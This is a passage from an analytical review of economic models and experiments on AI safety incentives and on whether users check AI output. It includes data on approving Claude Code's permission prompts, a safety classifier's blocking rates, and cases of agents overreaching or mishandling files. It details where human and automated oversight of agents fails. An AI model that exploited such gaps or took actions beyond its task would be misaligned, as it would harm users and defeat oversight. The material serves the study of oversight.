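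That may still be too little safety, because the level that maximises an industry's profits may not be best for anyone else. Tsoy also calculates the level that would maximise profits plus consumers' gains from the products. In the same example, the five firms fall about 3% short of that level, and would exceed it only if there were more than seven firms. Even this calculation leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers.

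The provider may invest too little because it receives only part of the value its safety training creates. It invests about a quarter of what would maximise industry profit if the two sides have equal bargaining power, firms pay a flat subscription, and the value of the provider's safety data to firms grows with the square root of the amount of data. The firms would gain by jointly paying the provider to do more, but each negotiates alone. As long as they do some safety training themselves, they make up the shortfall, so the final products are just as safe, but making them safe costs more. Products are less safe only when the firms rely entirely on the provider.

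This is hopeful for users who don't check, since a business customer with a reputation to protect may check for them. But an accident hurts the business only if somebody notices it. If half of all accidents went unnoticed, the firms in the example would aim for a safety level 29% lower. Tsoy also limits the model to frequent, minor failures and leaves out catastrophic ones.

### Firms that bear only part of the harm

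Catalini and colleagues consider firms that use AI agents whose mistakes mostly hurt others. They describe verification as a public good, because one firm's checks produce tools, precedents and safety knowledge that other firms can use. Each firm pays the full cost of its own checks but considers only the share of the harm it bears. If the cost of one more check rises in proportion to the number already done, and each check prevents the same amount of harm, a firm that bears 10% of the harm does a tenth of the checking that would be best for society. As that share approaches zero, so does the amount of checking. Careful firms have higher costs and lose business to careless ones, because buyers can't tell verified work from unverified work.

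Liability here includes insurance, law enforcement and damage to reputation, so the result is close to the claim that a firm with nothing to lose from harm spends nothing on preventing it. Weak laws alone would not necessarily end verification. In the two previous models, firms made an effort without any legal liability because they could lose customers.

Full liability might not be enough either, because a firm that pays for all the harm its own agents cause still earns nothing from what other firms learn from its checks. Catalini and colleagues use a single formula for both problems and leave the full formal treatment to a later version of the paper, so this part of their argument is more of a sketch than a proof.

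They also explain why checking may take longer over time. People learn to spot mistakes by doing the work themselves, and in the model their experience fades unless they keep doing it. If automation halves the work people do by hand and no training replaces it, their experience eventually halves and each check takes twice as long. In the simulations of Bashir and colleagues, spot-checkers did well only when the checking cost was below about 0.2, so a doubling from 0.1 would bring users to the edge of that range. This could happen even if the AI system's reliability didn't change.

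### Regulators who need a reason to enforce

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models regulators as players with their own interests. A regulator can pay to enforce the rules or do nothing. Either way, it receives 4 units whenever a user adopts an AI product, for example because taxes on AI sales fund it. A developer also earns 4 units from each sale, pays 0.5 if it builds safely, and loses 1.5 if a regulator catches it selling an unsafe product.

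If users can't tell good regulators from bad ones, a regulator gets the same funding whether or not it enforces the rules, so it always does better by not enforcing them. Enforcement then dies out, and so does safe development. Larger fines make no difference, because no regulator imposes them. Users adopt unsafe products if they still benefit from them and otherwise adopt nothing, as in the two-player game when sanctions are too small.

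Alalawi and colleagues first tried rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers. With a net reward of 1.5 per catch and an enforcement cost of 0.5, regulators gain from enforcement only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. Once most developers comply, regulators catch too few offenders to cover the enforcement cost, so they stop enforcing and unsafe developers return. If unsafe products still have some value to users, everyone adopts them, and the market cycles around a point where two thirds of developers build safely and a third of regulators enforce the rules. This resembles the cycle among users in the two-player game. If unsafe products harm users, adoption can collapse instead.

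The other remedy is conditional trust, where users adopt a product only if its regulator has a good reputation. A lax regulator then loses its income from those users, even when there are no unsafe developers left to catch. Based on the payoffs, if enforcement costs 0.5, regulators gain from enforcing once more than one user in eight behaves this way. In simulations at that cost, regulators enforced the rules, developers built safely and users adopted, whether or not unsafe products were harmful. But when enforcement cost 5, more than the 4 a regulator gets from adoption, conditional trust no longer made regulators reliable. Where unsafe products still had some value, it reduced adoption, because users avoided products that would have benefited them. The journal version, *Trust AI Regulation?* (2026), again finds that conditional trust works only if regulation isn't too expensive.

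This remedy depends on reputations that are public, accurate and effortless to look up. Users in this version can only trust conditionally or not adopt, so blind adoption isn't possible. If it were, and looking up a regulator took any effort, blind adopters could slowly displace the careful users while regulators enforced the rules, as in the two-player game. Conditional trust reduces the effort of checking, since one regulator covers many products, but somebody still has to check the regulator.

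### Journalists who check for everyone

*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds a fourth group, journalists and other opinion leaders, who might supply this information. A journalist can do the work of investigating and always give correct advice, or skip it and sometimes be wrong. Correct advice improves the journalist's reputation and wrong advice damages it, but only if users follow the advice. Users either follow the advice or never adopt AI.

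Investigating is worthwhile for a journalist when it costs less than the product of three quantities: the chance of being wrong without investigating, the reputation at stake, and the share of users who follow the advice. In the main examples, a journalist who doesn't investigate is wrong half the time. Suppose an investigation costs 0.5 and wrong advice lowers the journalist's reputation by 1. If correct advice raises it by 1, at least half of users must follow the journalist for investigating to be worthwhile. If correct advice raises it by 5, one user in six is enough. But if an investigation costs 5, correct advice must raise the journalist's reputation by more than 9, even when every user follows it.

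When journalists investigate developers directly, safety can last without any regulator. Balabanova and colleagues show that this outcome is stable if investigating is profitable for journalists and a sale is worth more to the developer than the safety cost. An unsafe developer gets a bad report and sells nothing, so fines are unnecessary. When journalists investigate regulators instead, a stable, safe outcome with wide adoption also requires that enforcement cost the regulator less than it gains from adoption, and that fines exceed the safety cost.

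Balabanova and colleagues present journalism as a possible substitute for regulation. In their model it also replaces users' own checks, because users cannot test a product themselves. One advantage is that journalists are rewarded for finding faults that each user would rather leave to somebody else.

However, the stability of the safe outcome depends on the odd assumption that lazy journalists are wrong just as often when every product is safe as when many are dangerous. In a safe market, a real journalist could recommend everything without investigating and nearly always be right. The reward for investigating would then shrink as products became safer, and unsafe developers could return, as they do when regulators earn money only by catching offenders. Journalists also need an audience. If users adopt products without reading about them first, investigating is no longer worthwhile, so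 complacency can undermine this safeguard too.

### Language models as players

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), language models play the user, the developer and the regulator in a game that uses the payoffs of Alalawi and colleagues. Each model received a description of its role and the payoffs, then chose an action. All three players in a game were copies of the same model, either GPT-4o or Mistral Large, both now several generations old.

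GPT-4o and Mistral Large reacted in opposite ways to conditional trust, which lets users take the regulator's reputation into account. In single-round games without it, GPT-4o's users mostly declined to trust AI. With it, they became more trusting, and GPT-4o's developers and regulators complied more, even when regulation was expensive. Mistral Large tended towards trust and compliance without conditional trust, but when it was introduced, users stopped trusting AI and developers stopped building safely. Over ten rounds, cooperation by GPT-4o's developers and regulators started high and declined, while Mistral Large's fell at first and then recovered.

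These simulations can show how particular AI systems would behave in such roles, which matters if organisations start to delegate such decisions to them. They can also reveal that a theoretical prediction is sensitive to details the equations leave out. But they are poor evidence about people. The same payoffs produced opposite results in two systems, and Buscemi and colleagues didn't compare either with human players. They suggest, as a hypothesis that needs testing, that the systems' answers reflect both the payoffs and patterns from the training data. Runs also differ partly because one system's output is random, whereas a human population contains people with different habits and skills.

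A more basic limit is that the experiment can't show users becoming complacent about checking. When trust is conditional, the payoff table already assumes that users respond to the regulator's reputation. The simulated user never has to decide whether to look up that reputation and can't get bored of doing so. The experiment therefore tests how language models respond to a table of rewards.

### Copying other people's habits

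People may also copy a habit because it is common, even if it doesn't benefit them. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates 400 users who repeatedly choose whether to do a task alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked, or use the AI and check its answer. They learn from experience how good the AI is. Checking an answer gives them accurate information, while accepting it unchecked gives them a vaguer and overly optimistic impression.

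When users in a network only learned from each other's experiences, their opinions of the AI became more alike, but on average they relied on it about as much as before. They checked less when seeing others use AI without checking made doing the same more attractive. With a weak AI and hard tasks, the share of tasks users checked fell from 29% without this social pressure to 0.2% when it was strongest, even though neither the AI nor the users' abilities had become any worse.

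The decline was gradual, which Biswas notes would make it harder to notice in practice. The result was the same whether users began with high or low trust in the AI. In a simplified version of the model, checking can fail to return when the pressure eases, but this did not happen in the full simulations.

Biswas then compared ways to restore checking at a medium level of social pressure. The table also shows regret, or how much users lose by not making the best available choice.

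| Change | Tasks on which users check | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.22 |
| Cheaper checking | 12% | 0.24 |
| Weaker influence of other people's unchecked use | 17% | 0.20 |
| Visible checking by other people | 100% | 0.07 |

Letting users see others check reversed the process, because each person who checked made others more likely to check. Cutting the cost of a check by three quarters tripled checking but did not lower regret. Biswas concludes that changing what users see others do works better than only lowering the cost of checking. This appears to contradict the two-player game, in which low checking costs did much to preserve safety.

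The contradiction comes partly from the sizes of the changes. On a hard task of average difficulty, making checking easier saved a user about 0.11 units. Making checking visible could add up to 1 unit to its appeal, about nine times as much. Even removing the effort of checking entirely would have saved only 0.15 units, half the maximum social pull of 0.3 towards unchecked use. The comparison shows that a small saving doesn't overcome a larger social pull, but it gives little evidence of what an equally large saving would do. Biswas's own sensitivity analysis also ranks the effort of checking as the most influential factor under these conditions, for both regret and uncritical reliance.

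Regret is also a misleading measure of whether easier checking helps users. When checking is the best choice, making it easier increases the benefit a user could get from it. Someone who still accepts answers unchecked is no worse off than before, but their regret rises because they miss a larger benefit. Users could therefore be better off overall despite the rise in regret from 0.22 to 0.24.

The social pressure is an assumption, and Biswas proposes measuring it by tracking how people's checking changes with what they see their colleagues do. It may be weak in many jobs, since people can't tell from a colleague's finished report whether anyone checked the AI's contribution. Making checks visible in those jobs would also take deliberate effort, such as adding a note of who verified what.

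The AI's quality is fixed in this model, so it can't show how developers would respond, but the payoffs in *Trust or Check?* give some idea. Suppose every user checks at random in 4% of rounds and leaves after finding that the product is unsafe. An unsafe developer then keeps a customer for an average of 8.4 rounds out of ten and earns 32.7 units, less than the 35 it would earn by building safely. If users check in only 0.2% of rounds, it earns 38.6, more than it would by building safely. Building safely earns more once users check in over about 2.4% of rounds, provided that a single check always exposes an unsafe product. Making checks easier could therefore matter a great deal to developers if it raised the rate from almost nothing to a few per cent, even if most users still imitated others.

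## Experiments on whether people check

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how well people monitor automation. Volunteers in a flight simulation steered, managed fuel and watched over an automated system that corrected engine faults but sometimes missed one. Those whose system was equally reliable throughout overlooked far more of the missed faults than those whose system alternated between higher and lower reliability. When watching the system was their only job, people caught nearly every fault it missed. They could see the faults, but they stopped looking when the automation was steady and they had other work to do.

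In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 recruiters to judge job applications. He gave most of the recruiters help from an AI, whose quality he varied. Those with the better AI put in less effort and judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse one. They may have been complacent, but they may also have been sensibly saving effort, since a recruiter doesn't bear the full loss from a bad hire.

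Later experiments have charged people for checking, given them chatbots that are secretly wrong, and planted errors in the work of AI agents.

### Checks that cost money

The closest laboratory test of the theory did not involve AI. In *Trust, but verify?* (Goeschl and Jarke, 2014), 152 students in Heidelberg played a game in fixed pairs for twelve rounds. In each round, the first player could take a safe 15 tokens or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player could share the gains, which left the first player with 30 tokens, or keep them, which left the first player with 5. The first player is like a user deciding whether to adopt a product, and the second is like its developer.

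Some first players learned automatically what their partner had done. Others had to ask, either for free or for a fee of five tokens, a third of what they gained when a partner shared. The second player never found out whether the first had looked.

When looking was free, first players looked all 233 times they trusted their partner. When it cost five tokens, they looked 119 times out of 254, or 47%. Most paid to look in the early rounds, but after the fifth round not looking was more common. They generally cut back only after seeing their partner behave well, and many still checked occasionally afterwards. The students behaved roughly like the spot-checker in the game-theoretic models, although no one had suggested that strategy to them.

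Charging a fee to look didn't make people less willing to trust. First players trusted their partner in 64% of rounds when they learned the result automatically, 69% when looking was free and 71% when it cost money, differences that could be due to chance. In the journal version, Goeschl and Jarke (2017) compared a low fee, a high fee and a condition in which nobody could look. Trust again did not differ significantly, and when looking cost money, first players who trusted usually did so without looking.

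Complacency doesn't explain all of the decline over the rounds. The students knew the game would end after round twelve, so a check in round eleven could inform only one more decision, and a check in round twelve was useless. Chatbot users have no known last round. The students also paid money to check, and people may weigh money more carefully than a minute of their time.

### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

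*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Each person attempted seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions tempt people to give a wrong answer that comes to mind easily. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Many people think of ten cents, but the answer is five.

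Most participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always with a short, confident explanation. The table shows the percentage of puzzles people solved in the first and third experiments.

| Setting | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
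| First experiment, in a laboratory | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, 238 people had access to the chatbot and 121 did not. The people with access opened it for just over half of the puzzles. When they opened it, they gave its answer 80% of the time if it was wrong and 93% of the time if it was right, so they were somewhat able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

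The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were ones that people find tempting even without it. People without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. Accuracy fell by about 27 percentage points among people who opened the chatbot, if those who left it closed did as well as those who never had one.

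Relying on this chatbot may have been reasonable. People with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles, averaged over its right and wrong answers, which was five percentage points more than people without it. Someone who copied every answer would have got about half of them right with almost no effort. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, so they had little reason to put in more effort.

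People's confidence in their answers is more worrying. Those with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without it. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident, apparently because they didn't notice the errors.

The second experiment tested time pressure on 485 people, about half of whom had 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, the time limit reduced accuracy from 47% to 33%. It barely changed how often people opened the chatbot or how often they followed its wrong answers (75% of the time without the limit and 72% with it). But when the chatbot was wrong, people with the time limit were less likely to find the right answer. They did so only 6% of the time, and another 14% of the time they rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong. The time limit therefore seems to have reduced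 people's success at checking more than their scepticism.

In the third experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave offered some participants 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for everyone else. They still did much worse with a wrong chatbot than with none, and having a chatbot that was wrong half the time gave them no advantage overall.

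The same people got both the bonus and the feedback, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The bonus gave people a stronger reason to avoid errors, as larger losses from errors would. From the feedback, people learned when they had made a mistake without having to check. If the feedback caused most of the effect, a policy of paying people to be careful would achieve much less than these results suggest.

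People differed a good deal in how often they accepted wrong answers. Those who said they trusted AI more were more likely to accept them, while those who enjoyed effortful thinking or scored well on a reasoning test were less likely to. This matters because, in *Trust or Check?*, a careful minority can protect everyone.

These experiments used artificial puzzles in short sessions. They recorded people's final answers, which can't be used to tell whether someone checked and failed or never checked. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Steven Shaw similarly said that the work demonstrates the phenomenon but doesn't fully describe how people use AI.

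### Approving an agent's actions

AI agents carry out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions. A coding agent may ask permission before it runs a command, which gives the user a chance to check it. Reading a request usually takes only a few seconds, but a long task can produce dozens of them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest experiment on such requests. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, built on its Claude models. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, and the vendor recorded what the tester did.

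Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and risky) decides instead of the user. The classifier blocked 89% of them. Anthropic's totals imply the following breakdown.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

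Adding the testers' judgement to the classifier's would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it let through. The testers were a poor backup because they tended to miss the same commands as the classifier.

Testers also refused dangerous commands less often as a session went on, from about 17% of the time early on to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. This fits the idea that people approve out of habit, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Testers who got through 50 requests may have approved quickly from the start. And since about 83% of testers approved the command even early on, habits formed during the session can explain only a small part of the failure.

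Low stakes may explain more of it. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been destroyed. They may also have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. A developer guarding a company's database might be more careful. On the other hand, people who know that someone is evaluating them have a reason to be more careful than usual.

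Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it used the study to justify making auto mode the default. The comparison also counts only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. To judge the result, readers would need to know how often auto mode blocked harmless commands in the same sessions, which Anthropic doesn't report. These problems don't improve the testers' own score, but they weaken the case that the classifier is a good replacement.

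People did much better in a smaller experiment that was not tied to a company's product decision. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 34 people decided whether to approve an agent's actions one at a time. Seven of the actions went further than the task required, and participants approved 40% of the requests for them (96 of 238).

The two experiments had different participants, tasks and definitions of a bad action, so it's hard to say why their refusal rates are so far apart. One possible explanation is that seeing an agent overreach gives people a reason to read the next request. Each person in the smaller experiment encountered seven bad actions, whereas each of Anthropic's testers encountered one.

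### Who checks a chatbot's answers

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded whether people tried to check an answer, while the experiments with puzzles and permission requests showed only whether people caught an error. They gave 199 people six factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person, each with a chatbot's answer. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. A button opened a web search for the question, and a browser extension logged the pages people visited. Participants earned a bonus of ten pence for each question they answered correctly.

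People mostly did the same thing on every question. Eighty-two visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 never did. Whether the chatbot was right made no measurable difference to whether they visited these sites. They did so less if they generally trusted chatbots, and more when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot.

The share of people who always looked, 41%, is well above the 11% that is enough to keep developers building safe systems in *Trust or Check?*. But that calculation assumes that a check reveals the truth. In this experiment, visiting ordinary websites did not predict more correct answers, and consulting another AI tool predicted only slightly more. Ordinary lookups probably work better, because Yazan and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which online sources conflict. The experiment may also overstate how careful people are, because it required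 a tracking extension that reminded them they were being watched, and Yazan and colleagues excluded people who rushed through while copying every answer.

Half of the participants had a warm chatbot, which used emojis and praised the question, and half had a neutral one. Warmth didn't change how often people checked, but it roughly doubled the odds that they agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong. The evidence for that increase is weak, because warmth had no clear effect on agreement across all the answers, or on how many questions people got right when the chatbot was wrong.

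People often fail to focus their checking on the answers that are wrong. In an experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw a language model's plain answers checked wrong ones no more often than right ones. When the interface showed how uncertain the model was about an answer as a whole, people reported searching the internet for 51% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones. Marking individual words did not produce this gap. A useful mark therefore directs people's effort towards the answers that need checking, as well as reminding them to check.

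### Warnings, explanations and sources

Many organisations offer chatbots under their own name, such as an airline's booking assistant or a hospital's advice service. Customers may assume the organisation has checked what its chatbot tells them. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed the evidence on whether people question such advice. They found few direct studies, so they drew mainly on experiments with search tools, quizzes and medical questions.

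General warnings did little. Kıyak and colleagues showed some medical students the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but it didn't change how often they took its diagnostic advice. Spearing and colleagues made people more sceptical of AI in general, but specific false claims from an AI influenced them as much as before.

More specific help worked better. People caught more of an AI system's errors in three kinds of task when Cabrera, Perer and Hong told them where it tended to fail. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on a chatbot's wrong answers when it cited its sources, but explanations made them rely more on right and wrong answers alike. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete.

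Bo and colleagues had 400 people solve logic and estimation problems, and tested three ways to make them more cautious about AI advice: a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only hinted at the answer. Each method reduced reliance on wrong answers in at least some cases, but people generally got no better at telling good advice from bad, and some became more confident after poor decisions.

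Nearly all of these studies measured whether people acted on an answer, and few measured whether they checked it. Someone can reject an answer on a hunch, or accept it after checking it carefully. A developer's incentives depend on whether customers check, because customers who reject answers on a hunch punish careful and careless companies equally.

### Which causes cheaper checking would remove

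The experiments suggest at least five reasons why people miss errors: the time or money a check takes, habit, the rarity of errors, a persuasive style, and an inability to judge the answer. Most of the experiments mix several of these. Making checks faster or cheaper would help with some much more than with others.

**Cost and effort.** The evidence is clearest for this factor, since removing the five-token fee for checking raised checking from 47% to 100% in Goeschl and Jarke's game. There is also some evidence from AI advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* found that explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers in maze tasks when they made checking much easier than solving the maze. But a free check in Goeschl and Jarke's game took one click and was always accurate. A web search was also one click away in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, yet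 nearly a third of participants never visited an ordinary website, perhaps because reading the results took effort.

A permission request already takes only seconds to read, so making requests quicker to read would probably not help much. The number of requests seems to matter more. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, software practitioners described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar requests. According to the study, repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or time pressure rather than growing trust.

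Asking people to approve fewer actions can let more overreach through. In the experiment with 34 step-by-step approvers, another group wrote rules in advance about what the agent could do. In the first batch of participants, this group's rules and approvals together stopped 25 percentage points less overreach than step-by-step approval did. Only 16 people in that batch wrote rules, but the full sample gave a similar result. Setting rules once saves effort, but people have to foresee actions they might have refused on sight.

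People may stop checking because errors are rare. If 1 answer in 1,000 is wrong and an error wastes 30 minutes, a check is worth making only if it takes less than 1.8 seconds, and hardly any human check is that quick. Dell'Acqua's recruiters relaxed when their AI was better, which is some evidence that people respond to rarity. Rarity can't explain the results of Shaw and Nave, though, because their chatbot was wrong half the time. None of these experiments varied only the error rate, so nobody knows how much rarity contributes.

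If an answer's warm or fluent style persuades people without changing how often they check, making checks easier won't directly address the problem. But the direction of style's effect is uncertain. In a quiz experiment included in the review by Blanchard and colleagues, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin concluded that a polite chatbot made people less susceptible to false answers.

Some people look at an error and don't recognise it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files, found 31 in which the user had approved a request that showed a command but didn't make clear what it would do to the files. Making such requests faster to read would not help, but showing the command's effect could.

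In medical advice, the problem can go beyond a failure to check. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios. Participants using a chatbot identified a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than those using their usual resources. The chatbots alone did so in 95% of cases, so people often finished the conversation without a good answer that the chatbot could have given.

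Making checking easier would therefore help most when people know what to look for and stop checking only because it takes effort. When they can't recognise an error, they also need help judging the output, such as a preview of what a command would do or a comparison of an answer with its source.

### Nobody plays the developer

In all of the AI experiments, the quality of the system stayed the same however carefully people checked it. The experiments can show how many errors users catch, but not how a developer would react if users caught fewer.

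With the payoffs in *Trust or Check?*, a developer does better by making its product safe if users catch a failure in more than about 2.4% of rounds. If users notice 17% of failures, as Anthropic's testers did early on, an unsafe product would have to fail in at least 14% of rounds to reach that threshold. If they notice 5%, it would have to fail in about half. Users as inattentive as the testers would therefore deter a developer only if its unsafe product failed often, so a product with rare but severe failures could still be worth selling.

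Goeschl and Jarke's game is the only experiment here in which the player being checked could respond. When looking cost money, second players correctly expected their partners to look less as the game went on, and more of them kept the gains in the later rounds. The first player's share of the pair's earnings fell from 47% in the first six rounds to 39% in the last six. When looking was free, it fell only from 48% to 45%. The fee did not significantly reduce the pairs' total earnings, but more of the money went to the second player.

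The second players' incentives explain when they cheated. A second player who kept the gains got 25 extra tokens at once, but lost 10 tokens in each remaining round if the first player found out and stopped trusting. Cheating was profitable only in the last three rounds when first players always checked, but from round seven onwards when they checked 47% of the time.

Second players who cheated also put the chance that their partner would look at 47% on average, compared with 68% among those who shared. But they gave these estimates after choosing, so some may have been justifying what they had just done. First players were about as confident in their partners as when looking was free. They didn't expect checking less to change how their partners behaved.

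A student playing twelve rounds with one partner is still in a very different position from an AI company. A company sells the same product to many people, can often see how they use it, and takes months to change its safety work. Its leaders may also worry about lawsuits, staff objections or their own consciences. A closer test would let some participants choose how much to spend on the safety of a product that many others then use, and would vary how much those users pay to check it.

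## Usage records, surveys and cases of unchecked work

The experiments tested people on planted errors, usually in tasks where they had little to lose, whereas usage records, surveys and court cases come from ordinary work. Usage records show every approval a user gave, but not whether the user read the request. Surveys can cover many countries and occupations, but people may forget how often they skipped a check or prefer not to admit it. Court cases can establish who failed to check and who bore the consequences, but not how common such failures are.

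### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the best evidence that people supervise an AI agent differently as they gain experience. It covers people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. By default, the agent asked for approval before each action, but users could turn this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

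Users can also interrupt the agent while it works. Users with around ten sessions of experience did so in about 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

The rise in automatic approval looks like complacency, with users no longer reading requests because nothing has gone wrong so far. But interruptions have also risen, which suggests that users are moving to selective supervision, the explanation Anthropic leans towards. New users approve each action in advance and have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when it goes off course.

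That explanation is reassuring only if the extra interruptions make up for the refusals users gave up by turning off the prompts. Anthropic doesn't report a combined total, but a rough estimate is possible. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of prompts, so they refused 7%. If a turn triggers two prompts, a user will refuse at least one of them in about 14% of turns. The most experienced users ran about 20 percentage points more of their sessions without prompts than new users did, so they would have given up refusals in about 3% of all turns. They added interruptions in 4% of turns, which means they intervened slightly more overall. With five prompts per turn, they would have given up refusals in about 6% of turns and intervened less overall.

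Many interruptions are unrelated to safety. Anthropic had its Claude model sort 500,000 of them by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions even if they watched no more closely. But when a user watches closely and sees nothing wrong, the log doesn't record it.

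The comparison may also mix different kinds of people. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in the five months between the sign-up date and the study's publication averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start. If so, the figures overstate the effect of experience.

Some of the decline in supervision may be a sensible response to a better product. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate doubled on the hardest tasks Anthropic's staff gave it, and the staff's interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

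Most actions also carry little risk. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But people supervised simple work more than complex work. Some human involvement was apparent in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. If errors in complex tasks do more damage, those tasks need more supervision, although approving every step of a long task takes much more time.

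Anthropic points out that coding suits selective supervision unusually well because a programmer can test the finished code before releasing it. Someone checking legal or medical advice has no equivalent test. An interruption also comes too late if the agent has already published a password or deleted the only copy of a file.

### Why a high approval rate doesn't prove inattention

When Anthropic made automatic review the default in August 2026, it reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. It took this as a sign that many users approve them by reflex, though it acknowledged that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

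The approval rate is almost useless for measuring how well users catch dangerous commands, because such commands are rare. Suppose that 1 prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command, and that users refuse 3% of the harmless commands because they would prefer a different approach. They would approve 96.9% of prompts if they caught every dangerous command and 97.0% if they caught none.

Users who refuse 3% of prompts aren't obviously too permissive. In an earlier Anthropic test, the auto-mode classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the test sample may have included routine actions that wouldn't have triggered a prompt.

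Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work, a much higher rate than for commands. They may read plans more carefully because plans come up less often and affect everything that follows. But a plan can also be unsuitable in harmless ways, such as using a method the user dislikes, so users would reject plans more often than commands even if they read both with equal care.

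The approval rate doesn't show whether users are paying attention, because it doesn't measure whether they refuse dangerous commands more often than harmless ones. Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence, since most of its 1,053 testers approved a planted dangerous command.

Users' settings are more informative, because a user who turns off a prompt can't be reading it. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any command, and another 43% have rules nearly as broad, such as allowing any Python program. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed permissions or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

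These users no longer check each action in advance, but they may still review the result. A programmer might let the agent edit freely, then read every changed line before releasing the software. That review protects the software, but it doesn't stop the agent from sending private data elsewhere while it works.

Anthropic also looked for harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier instead. So manual approval does let serious harm through in real work. The comparison between the two modes is less certain, because users chose their own mode and the sessions flagged in each may differ.

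### What people say about checking

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. The University of Melbourne ran the survey with funding from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. Among employees who use AI, 66% said they had relied on its output at work without evaluating it.

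The survey asked how often people had "relied on AI output without evaluating the information" at work. Of the respondents, 34% chose never, 24% rarely, and 42% sometimes, often or very often. The 66% who didn't choose never include people who skipped a single check, and the question didn't distinguish a draft email from a financial forecast. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), the press release for the survey, gave the 66% figure without the answer scale, which makes relying on unchecked output sound like a regular habit.

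About 56% of the same employees said they check AI output for accuracy most of the time or always before using it. Since this and the 66% who had sometimes not checked add up to 122%, at least 22% must have given both answers. These people usually check, so they are more like spot-checkers than blind adopters. Some of the others may also have skipped only checks that weren't worth making.

Only 46% of all respondents said they were willing to trust AI, but this shouldn't be subtracted from the 66% because it includes people who never use AI at work. Among employees, 53% were willing to trust it for work. If employees who use AI answered like employees in general, at least 13% of them had skipped a check without being willing to trust AI. This minimum is probably lower, because the survey found that people who use AI often tend to trust it more.

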